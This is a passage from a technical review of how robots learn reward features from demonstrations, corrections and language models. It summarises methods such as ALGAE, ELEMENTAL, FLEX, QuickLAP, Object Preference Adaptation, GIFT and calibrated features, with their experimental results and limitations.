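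The *graph model* leaves more for the network to learn. It represents the hand and each object's centre and corners as points, and passes information along lines connecting them. Some lines connect different objects, so this model can represent an open cup next to a laptop, which the relational model can't. One version scales distances by a fixed amount and passes information twice. The other, SoftGraph, limits the influence of large or distant objects and passes information once.

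Ngui and colleagues ran three tests with varying numbers of traces. The robot had to avoid a laptop, then avoid a laptop with a cup beside it, and finally avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. They used Feature Expansive Reward Learning for comparison.

| Test | Type of trace | Feature Expansive Reward Learning | Relational model | Graph models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Arm moves | Learned | Learned | Learned, but one version needed more data |
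| Avoid the laptop | Objects move | Found only small areas above the laptop | Learned | Avoided too wide an area |
| Laptop beside a cup | Arm moves | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Laptop beside a cup | Objects move | Failed | Close to the true feature | Avoided too wide an area |
| Only with an open cup | Arm moves | Same feature for open and closed cups | More error with the closed cup than the graph models | Almost no error with the closed cup |

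The second test gives the best evidence for using traces that move the objects. With arm traces, every model learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood. When the traces moved the laptop, the relational model learned to avoid the laptop itself, and did so in its new position.

The third test provides little evidence about environment edits because it used only movements of the arm. Half of the traces showed the arm carrying a closed cup, with the instruction that the feature should stay constant. Feature Expansive Reward Learning couldn't have passed, since its inputs don't include whether a cup is open. The graph models' success suggests that they are better at learning when an attribute matters, but their ability to combine information from any objects may also explain why they avoided too much in the first two tests. An engineer would therefore have to choose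 between the models without knowing which kind of feature people will want to teach.

The researchers made all the traces themselves and leave a user study to future work, so it isn't known whether other people would find it natural to rearrange a table to correct a robot. Some objects, such as stoves, are also hard to move. Ngui and colleagues avoid this problem by working in extended reality, where a person wearing a headset can move virtual objects or swap a full cup for an empty one. The attributes still come from a handwritten list, so the models can't learn to avoid wet objects if the list doesn't include "wet".

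### What the person has to do

To teach a feature, people have to know which one is missing. Bobu and colleagues argue that it is fair to assume a person knows this when they have just corrected the robot. But they told the participants in their study which features to teach, so they didn't test this assumption.

There is some reason for doubt, because a robot can't name a feature it lacks. In the real-arm study by Merker and colleagues, extra demonstrations helped only when the robot named the neglected feature, even though the researchers had reminded people of all four goals beforehand.

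People also have to be able to show the feature, which Bobu and colleagues expect to be difficult for abstract ideas such as comfort and for rules that apply abruptly at a boundary. Even a simple trace can be risky, because it starts where the robot shouldn't be, for example with a full mug above a laptop. Ngui, McBeth and colleagues built the headset system in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024) to avoid this danger. Ten traces of a virtual arm produced table, laptop and personal-distance features about as accurate as those from ten traces of a real one. The laptop feature was slightly more accurate in the headset, where a translucent column showed the space above the laptop. These traces also came from the researchers.

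An alternative is to ask questions that don't require people to separate their preferences into features. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show someone three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. They then train a network to place similar trajectories close together. Ten people answered 100 questions each, and the resulting representation predicted the two relevant features about twice as well as an untrained network. In simulations with a robot arm, 100 questions in total were too few to be useful. Some participants found it hard to choose when both features differed.

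A badly taught feature can make the reward worse, and the procedure doesn't check new features before using them. Bobu and colleagues suggest repeating the β test with the new feature included, or showing the person what the robot has learned. Their user study gives some support to the second idea. People who taught all three features better than average were more confident that the robot had learned correctly before they saw the results (p = 0.001).

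Finally, people have to repeat the work for each feature. In the experiments, a reward with three features took up to 30 traces and three demonstrations. At ten traces per feature, teaching separate distance features for 50 kitchen objects would take 500 traces. By contrast, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* can add a feature after a single spoken correction.

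## Language models that write and edit features

Providing ten feature traces is a lot of work to convey something most people would guess. People who see a cup of coffee being moved on a detour around a laptop will suspect that the laptop is the reason, because they know coffee can damage electronics. Language models have learned much of this background knowledge from text. Several research groups therefore use a language model to propose the missing feature and write the code that computes it, but still learn the weights from demonstrations.

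### One missing feature at a time

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, call their method ALGAE. It starts with demonstrations and an incomplete list of features, then repeats five steps:

1. Plan the best trajectory under the current reward.
2. Give a language model this plan, a demonstration, a description of the task and scene, and the names of the features already on the list. Ask for the one new feature that best explains what the demonstration did better.
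3. Ask the language model for code that computes the feature from recorded states, and add the feature to the list.
4. Refit all the weights with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
5. Plan again, and stop if the new plan is close enough to the demonstration.

Step 2 uses a plan instead of the weights because a language model can interpret two contrasting trajectories more easily than a list of numbers. Adding one feature per round keeps the feature list short.

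In the three-path example, suppose the robot has learned its weights on the clear table, and someone then demonstrates path C with the laptop present. The robot plans B. C is longer than B and avoids the laptop, and length is already on the feature list, so the language model will probably name the laptop. To learn the laptop's weight, the robot needs the clear-table demonstrations as well as the new one. If the robot had refitted its two old weights to the laptop scene before step 1, it would have planned C itself, and the language model would have had no difference to explain.

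Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on small grids and on a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee. In each test, they left out one relevant feature during training and then moved either the goal or the relevant object. They compared ALGAE with a language model that listed all its candidate features at once, without seeing a demonstration, and with another that also chose the weights. The table shows normalized reward for the arm after an object had moved.

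| Missing feature | ALGAE | Features listed at once | Features and weights from the language model | Raw state | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

A reward learned from the raw state did no better than a random trajectory in the laptop test, whereas ALGAE came close to the best possible. Its advantage was much smaller elsewhere. For distance to the person, it tied with the language model that wrote the whole reward. When the goal moved instead, it was marginally behind (0.66 against 0.67). The table-height result is uncertain, with standard errors of 0.12 for ALGAE and 0.15 for the method with the closest score. On the grids, ALGAE scored between 0.99 and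 1.00 in every test.

The arm tests didn't give the language model many ways to go wrong. The scene description listed two objects, the laptop and the person, and the prompt mentioned that the cup was at risk of slipping. A test with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, was more demanding because the room also contained irrelevant objects. In one task the robot had to water a plant from the right height, and the researchers then changed the height of the pot. ALGAE's lead over the rewards written entirely by a language model was larger here than in simulation. The language model on its own tended to include the robot's position relative to every object in the room. (For safety, the researchers restricted the robot to poses near sensible ones, which limited how badly any reward could perform.)

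The stopping test in step 5 is harder to reproduce outside a laboratory. Peng and colleagues measured how far the plan was from the demonstration using the true features, including those the robot was supposed to discover. A deployed robot has only its own features, so it may miss a difference. If the person demonstrates path E, which has the same length and height as B but goes round the laptop, a robot that compares only length and height finds no difference between its plan and the demonstration. It then stops before adding a feature for the laptop. Peng and colleagues suggest asking the person whether the behaviour is right, which would solve this case but take more of the person's time.

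### Revising features from the gap in feature counts

*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) lets the language model change or delete features as well as add them. A vision-language model receives the simulator's code, a short description of the task and a picture of a demonstration, and drafts several features at once. For a walking robot, the picture overlays successive poses. For an arm opening a cabinet, it shows four key moments chosen by experts.

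The robot then learns weights and a policy together. The weights follow the maximum entropy gradient, with the current policy's average feature counts in place of the model's expected counts. After learning, the vision-language model receives the feature counts from the demonstrations and the policy, the weights and the length of the robot's runs. A large gap between the two counts for a feature suggests that its code contains an error, its scale is wrong or it should be removed. A weight near zero suggests that the feature may be unimportant. The vision-language model rewrites the features accordingly, and learning starts again.

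One of the paper's examples is a simulated humanoid that has to run as fast as possible. The first draft had three features:

| | Forward speed | Uprightness | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Learned behaviour | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Learned weight | 0.693 | −0.107 | −0.201 |

The robot ran too slowly and stayed more upright than the demonstrator, so the gradient made the weight on uprightness negative. Its runs also ended after 691 steps on average, compared with 1,000 in the demonstrations. In response, the vision-language model rescaled the features and added one for sideways speed. In the next round, the weight on uprightness was positive (0.253), the average run lasted 932 steps, and the robot reached 89% of the demonstrated speed, up from 70%.

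Chen and colleagues compared ELEMENTAL with Eureka, in which a language model writes the whole reward and needs no demonstrations. ELEMENTAL did better on eight of nine simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 42.3%. This figure uses the best of three runs for each method and counts one task as a 100% improvement because Eureka never produced a reward function that ran. Without the revision step, ELEMENTAL performed worse on all nine tasks, and its score on a robot hand task fell from 22.97 to 0.02. *GRACE*, a later method, also has a language model write whole reward programs, but from demonstrations.

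The score fell on all nine tasks when the demonstration was supplied as text, as in ALGAE, instead of as a picture. Chen and colleagues also object that ALGAE starts with all but one or two of the true features and needs a prompt written for each domain. Their own method relied on demonstrations from policies already trained by reinforcement learning, and a person moving a robot by hand might not match the quality of those demonstrations.

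To find out whether the language model was just recalling rewards published with the simulator, they changed a task in which a four-legged "ant" runs forward. They reversed the order of the numbers in the state, lowered gravity, or required the ant to run backwards. The averages over three runs, with standard deviations, were:

| Version of the task | Eureka | ELEMENTAL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.44 ± 2.45 | 6.80 ± 1.17 |
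| State reversed | 4.11 ± 2.07 | 7.40 ± 0.98 |
| Lower gravity | 2.94 ± 2.53 | 4.35 ± 1.20 |
| Running backwards | 3.51 ± 3.03 | 7.41 ± 1.25 |

Chen and colleagues report 41.3% better generalization, but that average uses the best of three runs and includes the original task. The same calculation on the three changed versions alone gives 47%. The results are weak evidence about memorisation, since reversing the state lowered Eureka's average by only 0.33, far less than the variation between runs. They also don't show that a finished reward transfers. A reward for running forward can't make an ant run backwards, so at least that version required learning again from a new demonstration. ELEMENTAL's features can use only the variables the simulator already supplies.

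### How unwanted features build up

ALGAE always prompts its language model for one more feature, so the model cannot delete a feature or answer that the list is complete. This works when the robot is missing a feature, but people also change their minds and give misleading corrections. If someone tells the robot to go near a bowl and later tells it to ignore the bowl, the second instruction calls for removing a feature, but ALGAE can only add another.

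Refitting could give the bowl a weight of zero, but a few demonstrations often don't determine that weight, as with the phone charger beside the laptop. Irrelevant features can then accumulate over months of use. If 8.6% of corrections added an irrelevant feature, a robot that never removed features would have an 83% chance of carrying at least one after 20 corrections.

FLEX, the 2026 method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, addresses this with three kinds of edit. The person watches the robot and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then edits the list in a fixed order:

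1. ADD first asks whether the existing features already cover the correction. If they don't, the language model names one new feature, here closeness to the laptop, and writes code for it.
2. GENERALIZE infers the purpose behind the correction and broadens the features that serve it. Closeness to the laptop becomes closeness to electronic devices.
3. MASK goes through the features one by one and removes those that the robot doesn't need, such as closeness to a bowl.

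ADD comes first so that the other two steps can process the new feature. If GENERALIZE ran before it, there would be no laptop feature to broaden, and the robot would need a second pass. MASK comes last because a feature's relevance can depend on its final form. Once the language has determined what the robot measures, the robot refits its weights to demonstrations, which determine how much each measurement counts.

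### Tests of adding, broadening and removing

The researchers first tested FLEX on 9 by 9 grids. In one, a robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle, while a fridge was irrelevant. They set up seven scenarios, each requiring a different combination of edits, and compared FLEX with three alternatives. ALGAE could only add features. Another listed as many features as possible and masked the irrelevant ones. The last used a single prompt to generate a complete new list. They scored each method by normalized reward.

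| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Mask a full list | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

FLEX matched or beat every alternative in each scenario. The researchers built the scenarios from FLEX's own three operations, which gives it an advantage, but the results still show what a robot loses when it lacks one of them. For example, ALGAE performed perfectly when a feature was missing but poorly when an old feature needed broadening.

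The comparison with the single prompt probably depends most on the language model. All the methods in the table used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as did the original ALGAE experiments and the main ELEMENTAL ones. OpenAI (2026) scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, before FLEX appeared, but left developers' access unchanged at the time. These scores therefore don't measure what current models can do. The experiments don't show whether a stronger model would make fewer mistakes within FLEX or do just as well with one prompt and no fixed sequence of steps.

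The next test was closer to long-term use. A simulated arm carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball through five stages, and the objects changed between stages. In the coffee version, the person wants to protect all electronics:

| Stage | Scene | Correction | Edit the stage calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | Go near the bowl (a mistake) | Add the bowl |
| 2 | Bowl and laptop | Don't spill on the laptop | Add the laptop |
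| 3 | Bowl overlapping the laptop | Ignore the bowl | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | Phone overlapping the laptop | Good, don't spill on the laptop | None |
| 5 | Phone alone | Don't spill on the phone either | Broaden laptop to electronics |

In Stage 4, the robot behaves correctly even though it has the wrong features. Avoiding the laptop also keeps the coffee away from the phone, so the person has no reason to object. The mistake appears only when someone removes the laptop.

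After each stage, the researchers tested the current feature list on all five stages. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and still did well on earlier and later stages. One likely reason is that GENERALIZE can broaden "laptop" to "electronics" at stage 2, before there is a phone to avoid. The three alternatives needed more corrections, and their performance fell as corrections accumulated. They gathered spurious features, failed to broaden older ones and fitted the latest scene too closely.

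Twelve people then went through the sequences with FLEX, ALGAE and the masking method, and typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX higher than ALGAE on completing the task (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and leaving other parts of the task alone (p = 0.047). Between FLEX and the masking method, only the difference in understanding was clearly significant (p = 0.031). People didn't find FLEX significantly easier to use than either of the other methods.

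The participants corrected a simulated arm because some of the alternatives moved erratically enough to be unsafe. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real Franka arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. This is reasonable evidence that FLEX can handle ordinary people's wording, but weaker evidence that it can find out what people want, since the researchers assigned the preferences and showed each participant the ideal trajectory.

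### When the person doesn't share the model's common sense

A stranger could have guessed every preference in these experiments. ALGAE and FLEX both acknowledge that the approach fails when a person's wishes differ from what the language model expects. For example, someone might want coffee kept away from a wooden bowl because the bowl is an heirloom, a preference the language model would not predict.

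Research on language-model rewards gives some idea of how common such differences could be. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), general reward models that were given no information about a user picked the response that suited that user 70–75% of the time. The paper attributes the remaining gap of more than 20 percentage points to personal preferences. Some of the gap may be ordinary error, and preferences about text may vary more than preferences about carrying coffee. Still, a robot that relied on general common sense for every correction would probably misjudge what a fair number of people want.

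Removing a relevant feature does more harm than adding an irrelevant one, because refitting can't restore a missing feature, while varied demonstrations can eventually bring an irrelevant feature's weight down. MASK has access to the person's earlier corrections, so it needn't discard a feature just because the latest sentence doesn't mention it. But it doesn't have access to the demonstrations, so it may miss a preference that the person has shown but never put into words. The language-model masks of Hwang and colleagues carry the same risk.

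Broadening a feature also requires guessing how broad to make it. In the tests, each object came with handwritten labels, and both the laptop and the phone were "metal" and "electronic". No demonstration with only these two devices could show which label mattered. The language model's knowledge of coffee helps by making "electronic" the more likely choice. But a person may mean exactly what they typed. In some grid scenarios, the researchers paired "Don't burn yourself on the stove" with a feature for the stove alone, and in others they paired it with one for all heat sources. Amin and colleagues, who use a language model to infer a person's intent and apply it to new objects, warn that the level of abstraction can vary unpredictably.

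### Code that runs but measures the wrong thing

Generated code sometimes fails to run, but this is easy to detect. In ELEMENTAL's first round, about 80% of the feature programs ran, while fewer than half of Eureka's complete reward programs did. When a program fails, ELEMENTAL sends the error message back to the model and lets it try up to three more times.

A reward program written by a language model can run without errors and still reward the wrong behaviour. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a language model that wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot. The model chose the right features (forward speed, uprightness and torso height) but combined them in a way that rewarded staying still. This supports using demonstrations to set the weights between features, as ALGAE and FLEX do. Learning the weights doesn't help when the mistake is inside a single feature, because changing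 that feature's weight can't correct it.

FLEX's prompts contain a less obvious example. They specify an average when several objects match a feature, and the sample code divides by the number of matches. Suppose the robot learns a weight of 4.16 for passing over an electronic device when the laptop is the only one on the table. If someone adds a phone far from every path, the penalty for passing over the laptop falls to 2.08, and paths B and C become equally good. With two phones there, the penalty falls to 1.39, and the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. Using the highest value among the devices, or their sum, would avoid this problem.

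FLEX also reports how often each operation's output differed from the expected edit. Over 105 trials, ADD was wrong in 8.6%, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one. FLEX's near-perfect rewards suggest that many such errors do little harm in a small grid, where a slightly wrong feature often leads to the same path, but they could matter more in a cluttered kitchen.

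### When a sentence is about weights

Suppose the robot already keeps its distance from the laptop, and the person says "stay even further away". The list of features is complete, so ADD has no feature to add, but the person wants a larger weight on an existing one. FLEX assumes that corrections carry information only about which features matter, so it does not use the request to change the weight. The person then has to supply a demonstration that stays further from the laptop.

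*QuickLAP* describes a method that does use such sentences to change the weights. When someone pushes the robot and speaks at the same time, one language-model query marks the features the sentence is about. A second estimates how much each marked weight should change, μ, and how confident that estimate is. For each feature, the robot then computes

θ_new = θ_old + (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

ΔΦ is how much the push changes the feature's count. The uncertainty σ² is small when the language model is confident. A larger Λ keeps the robot's new weight closer to its old one, and Λ is much larger for features that the sentence doesn't concern.

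Suppose the feature is distance from the laptop, the push raises its count by 2, and Λ = 5. The push alone would raise the weight by 0.4. The language model translates "even further away" into a weight increase of 2. If the confidence in this estimate is high, with σ² = 0.05, the weight rises by 1.68. If it is low, with σ² = 5, the weight rises by only 0.46, and the push accounts for most of the change.

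Fifteen people without expert training tried the method in a driving simulator, using a steering wheel and a microphone. The full method learned behaviour closer to the target than steering corrections alone (p = 0.040) or the language-based update alone (p = 0.015). With simulated instructions, the language-based update had done about as well as the full method, because those instructions referred directly to the robot's features. The participants gave less direct instructions, such as "move to the right lane", and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering it towards that obstacle.

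QuickLAP has a fixed list of features, so it can turn "even further away from the laptop" into a larger weight only if the robot already measures distance to the laptop. FLEX can create that measurement, but it can't use the words "even further".

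## Carrying learned features over to new objects and contexts

When a phone appears on the table, a robot that already avoids laptops could treat the phone as another laptop, or learn a single number for how strongly to avoid it, so it may not need a new feature. An existing feature can also start to matter more without a new object appearing, as when someone turns on a stove. Researchers have developed a method for each of these three cases, and all three methods keep most of what the robot has learned fixed.

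### A few numbers for each object

Shek and colleagues designed Object Preference Adaptation for changes like the factory's new scanner. A neural network learns how objects in general can attract the robot, repel it or make it turn. Each object has a short list of numbers, called its preference vector, that determines which of these effects it has and how strong they are.

The method represents the scene as a graph, with a line from each object to the robot. At every time step, the robot does three things:

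1. For each object i, it computes a few hand-written measurements bᵢ. These are the distance to the object relative to its size, the direction to it, and whether it lies towards the goal.
2. The network combines bᵢ with the object's preference vector cᵢ and outputs a push or pull, eᵢ.
3. The robot adds up the pushes and pulls and moves in the resulting direction:

v = Σᵢ eᵢ / ‖Σᵢ eᵢ‖

The goal counts as one of the objects. The same network handles every object, so people can add or remove objects without retraining it. A second network sets the robot's orientation in a similar way, but it also uses a learned rotation for each object so that the robot can hold an item at a particular angle to that object.

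Suppose the goal pulls a cup to the right with a force of (1, 0), and a laptop lies just below the cup's path. If the laptop exerts no force, the cup moves straight to the right. If the laptop's preference vector changes so that it pushes with a force of (0, 1), the two forces add up to (1, 1), and the cup moves diagonally away from the laptop.

The networks learn from artificial trajectories, so this stage needs no demonstrations. Shek and colleagues generated 3,000 trajectories for each network. In one set, objects attracted or repelled the robot, and in the other, the robot matched or ignored their orientation. One number per object was enough to control position. Values between "repel" and "attract" produce intermediate behaviour, so a new object can start at the midpoint, where the robot mostly ignores it.

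When someone pushes the arm, the robot freezes both networks and adjusts only the preference vectors until its own motion would end roughly where the push did. This takes five steps of gradient descent for position and 20 for orientation, or less than half a second. The search for a rotation can get stuck, so in practice the robot tries several random starting points, which takes one or two seconds. The method assumes that people care where a push ends, not what route it took.

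Object Preference Adaptation learns a policy, not a reward. Its preference vectors play a similar role to weights, but they determine which way to move at each moment and don't score a whole trajectory, so the robot can't use them to compare two complete routes. The forces can also oppose each other. If a person standing behind the robot attracts it with a force of (−1.2, 0) and the goal pulls with (1, 0), the robot moves away from the goal. In experiments with a real arm, the robot was sometimes drawn to the person and never reached its goal. The researchers then added a planner that made it reach the goal while staying as close as possible to the policy's path.

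### Presenting cans to an inspector

In the main experiment, the robot arm carried cans from one place to another and had to learn to bring each can close to a human inspector and hold it at a particular angle to them. People corrected the arm in one scene, and Shek and colleagues tested it in that scene and five new ones. They compared their method with the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, Mehta and Losey's network, and Feature Expansive Reward Learning.

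| Method | Corrections | Original scene | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Preference Adaptation | 1 | Low error | Low error |
| Weighted sum, exactly the right features | 1 | Lowest error | Lowest error |
| Weighted sum, long list of features | 1 | Wrong angle | Wrong angle |
| Mehta and Losey's network | 10 | Low error | Generalised poorly |
| Feature Expansive Reward Learning | 10 | High error | High error |

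The weighted sum with the right features did best, and it needed only one correction and one second of computation. It had an advantage because its features measured the same distance and angle that the researchers used to score every method, and they included it to show the lowest error one could expect. The result still shows that a weighted sum can express this task and that a single push can be enough to set the weights, so the hard part is having the right features.

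The learner with the long list lacked the correct angle. It had distance features for the person and five irrelevant objects, and it brought the can almost as close to the person as the other learner did. For the angle, the researchers applied 30 random rotations to the person and each of the five objects, which gave 180 rotation features. The closest of 30 random rotations is typically about 44 degrees off. Getting within 10 degrees would typically take about 2,500 rotations per object, or 15,000 features for all six. A weighted combination might come closer than any single feature, but the learner had to find it from one push, and 150 of the 180 features referred to the wrong object. Object Preference Adaptation avoids this problem because it can adjust the rotation continuously, so an engineer doesn't have to list the right one beforehand.

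The comparison with the two neural-network methods is less conclusive. The researchers stopped training after 120 seconds, the longest they considered reasonable for learning during a task, but Feature Expansive Reward Learning was still improving when they stopped. Mehta and Losey's network needed at least 30 seconds to match Object Preference Adaptation, and its poor results in new scenes suggest it had overfitted to the training scene.

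Shek and colleagues also tested their method with ten students, who corrected a simulated arm from a keyboard. In one task, a factory had installed a new barcode scanner, and the students had to show the arm how to scan the bottom of each bowl on the way to the bin. The students gave a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how well the robot understood them, although two thought the bowl should have gone closer to the scanner. In another task, the students turned a pan to the angle an inspector wanted. Afterwards, the robot's angle differed from theirs by about 30 degrees on average, which might be too much for a scanner that has to read a label.

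A demonstration on a real arm revealed two more problems. When someone corrected only the angle of a box, the arm's position barely changed, so almost any position preferences fitted the correction, and the robot often overwrote what it had learned about avoiding obstacles. The researchers solved this by accepting new preferences only when they fitted the correction much better than the old ones. The other problem is that the policy doesn't account for what the arm is holding. After people had taught it to present boxes, they had to correct it again for cans, which have their barcodes in a different place. For the same reason, it can't learn to keep full cups away from a laptop while still moving empty ones over it.

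### Treating a new object like a familiar one

With GIFT, which Amin and colleagues published in March 2026, people don't have to correct the robot when a new object appears. A language model decides whether the object plays the same role as one the robot already knows:

1. The robot learns a weighted-sum reward from demonstrations, using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
2. The language model compares the demonstrations with ordinary trajectories in the same scenes, such as shortest paths. It then describes what the person seems to want, for example to keep liquids away from electronics that water could damage.
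3. In a new scene, the language model matches each unfamiliar object to a training object that plays the same role. If there is no good match, it labels the object a "distractor".
4. The robot replaces the objects' labels, leaves their positions unchanged and plans with the reward it has already learned.

If f stands for the relabelling, the reward of a trajectory in the new scene is

R_new(τ) = R(f(τ)) = θ · Φ(f(τ))

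GIFT leaves the weights θ and the features Φ unchanged and labels the phone as a laptop. The GENERALIZE step in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* would instead rewrite the laptop feature's code to cover all electronics.

Suppose the coffee robot has learned a weight of 4.16 for passing over a laptop, and someone replaces the laptop with a phone. If the phone isn't relabelled, path B, which passes over it, has a reward of −6.76, and the robot takes that path. Labelling the phone as a laptop lowers B's reward to −10.92, which makes path C the best, at −8.84, without another demonstration. If the new object is a coaster, the language model should label it a distractor, and the robot takes B.

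The right match depends on the person's goal. If someone demonstrates putting a paintbrush in a backpack, they may be packing art supplies in general or only things for painting. Modelling clay matches the paintbrush in the first case but not the second.

### How well the matching works

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tasks with a simulated arm:

- carrying a mug without bringing liquids near objects that water could damage
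- sweeping paper items away from a spill
- packing a backpack with either art supplies or reading material
- storing either valuables or electronics in a drawer

The test scenes used a pool of more than 50 unseen objects. For each scene, the researchers took 250 pairs of trajectories and measured how often the reward scored the trajectory the person would prefer higher than the other. They compared GIFT with matching objects by appearance, matching them by the similarity of their descriptions, and using a language model to match them without giving it the person's intent.

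GIFT did about 20% better than the next-best method on the backpack and drawer tasks, where the same objects could serve different purposes, and about 7% better on the other two tasks.

The simpler methods' errors help explain the difference. Judged by appearance or by name, a toothbrush is more similar to a paintbrush than modelling clay is, so both methods tended to accept the toothbrush and reject the clay. A paper ring also looked similar to a diamond ring, while a laptop, which is valuable too, didn't. The researchers tried the similarity cut-off that worked best on the test objects themselves. This reduced some errors but increased others, because no cut-off can accept the clay and reject the toothbrush when the toothbrush has the higher similarity score. The language model without the intent made a different kind of mistake, often labelling relevant objects as distractors.

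Amin and colleagues then repeated two of the tasks with a real Franka arm, inferring the intent from demonstrations on that arm. The robot scored trajectories that each handled a different unseen object, and it correctly favoured packing the modelling clay and storing an iPhone. The test was small, but it shows that the language model could infer a usable intent from less tidy demonstrations.

### What the error bound covers

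Relabelling could distort the reward, so the paper's appendix gives a limit on how much it can change. Let K(s, s′) be the similarity of two states given the person's intent, from 0 to 1. Suppose the learned reward never differs between two states by more than L(1 − K), where L is a constant. Then

|R(f(τ)) − R(τ)| ≤ L Σₜ (1 − K(f(sₜ), sₜ))

If L = 4 and each of ten steps has a similarity of 0.95, relabelling can change the reward by at most 4 × 10 × 0.05 = 2.

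The bound provides little reassurance in practice. GIFT makes only yes-or-no matches, so K is 1 when the language model matches a phone to a laptop, and the bound is then 0. But relabelling the phone changed path B's reward by 4.16. The bound doesn't hold here because its assumption is false: the learned reward penalises passing over laptops and ignores phones. Changing that is the reason for relabelling the phone in the first place. (Amin and colleagues suggest that a graded similarity score could satisfy the assumption, and they present the bound as an intuition for the version they built.)

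The bound also compares the relabelled reward with the learned reward, not with what the person wants. If the language model wrongly matched a coaster to the laptop, K would again be 1 and the bound 0, even though the robot would take an unnecessary detour.

### When no familiar object plays the role

GIFT can reuse only the roles that appeared in training. If the factory robot trained with only a bin and some obstacles, no training object has the role of the new scanner. The language model might label the scanner a distractor, in which case the robot ignores it, or match it to the bin, in which case the robot may try to deliver the item there. The fixed features and weights can't produce the right behaviour in either case.

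The robot also can't detect this failure from the "distractor" label, which covers both objects that don't matter and objects that matter in a way the robot has never seen. Nothing therefore prompts it to ask the person about the scanner. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT doesn't yet measure its confidence or decline to answer when it is uncertain.

Even a correct match can ignore differences that should change the penalty. A cheap calculator labelled as a laptop gets the full penalty of 4.16, even if its owner would accept a small risk to save time. The experiments also supplied a text description of every object, but a deployed robot would have to recognise objects itself. A wrong description could lead to a wrong match.

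### Letting the context reshape a feature

Relabelling doesn't help the kitchen robot when someone switches on the stove, because the stove is already a familiar object. The researchers who described that robot proposed *calibrated features* in June 2025. A small neural network gᵢ takes an existing feature φᵢ and changes its value according to the context:

R(s) = Σᵢ θᵢ φ′ᵢ(s), where φ′ᵢ(s) = gᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

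The weight θᵢ stays the same whether the stove is hot or cold.

One function in the simulations shows how this works. Let d be the distance from the stove and h its heat, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The calibrated feature equals 1 when the stove is off. Otherwise it is (d + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

| Stove | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.8 | Distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
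| Off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half heat | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Full heat | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

Suppose the weight is 2. Moving from a distance of 0.8 to 1.0 gains nothing when the stove is off, 0.52 at half heat and 1.52 at full heat. With the same weight on the original distance, the gain would always be 0.4.

To train the network, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it keeps a more appropriate distance from the stove, given how hot the stove is. The person picks one or says they are equal. The robot trains the network on these answers with the same probability formula that Feature Expansive Reward Learning uses for pairs of states in a trace.

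In an ordinary comparison, a person judges which state is better overall, so the answer also depends on every other feature and its weight. Asking about one feature at a time separates the effect of the heat from the person's other preferences. Answers of "equal" are useful too, because the network learns from them when distance doesn't matter.

### Testing calibrated features

The researchers tested the method in three simulated settings, in which an arm carried a block, a cup or a kitchen utensil near a stove. Each setting had three features, whose effects could depend on the stove's heat, the block's weight, how full the cup was or how sharp the utensil was. For instance, a heavier block should stay closer to the table.

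Simulated people first answered 100 questions about each calibrated feature. The robot then froze these features and learned weights for ten new sets of preferences from ordinary comparisons. The alternatives were neural networks that received the same number of questions in the first stage but had to learn preferences and the effects of context together. The table shows how often each method predicted the better of two states.

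| Setting | Features that depend on context | Calibrated, 5 comparisons | Best alternative, 5 comparisons | Calibrated, 10 comparisons | Best alternative, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stove distance | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block | All three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | All three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | All three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

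Across all tests with five comparisons, the advantage ranged from 3.9 to 14.9 percentage points. The researchers report that the alternatives needed ten times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. That figure excludes the 100 to 300 questions in the first stage. However, the robot can reuse a calibrated feature in any later task, while the alternatives had to be retrained when a different set of features depended on context.

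The simulations favoured the new method because the true rewards were weighted sums of features that changed with context. Even so, the method often failed to learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off or the cup is empty. The heat varied continuously, and a random value is almost never exactly zero, so the training questions hardly ever showed a stove that was completely off. The researchers didn't see this failure when they used a few fixed heat settings, including "off".

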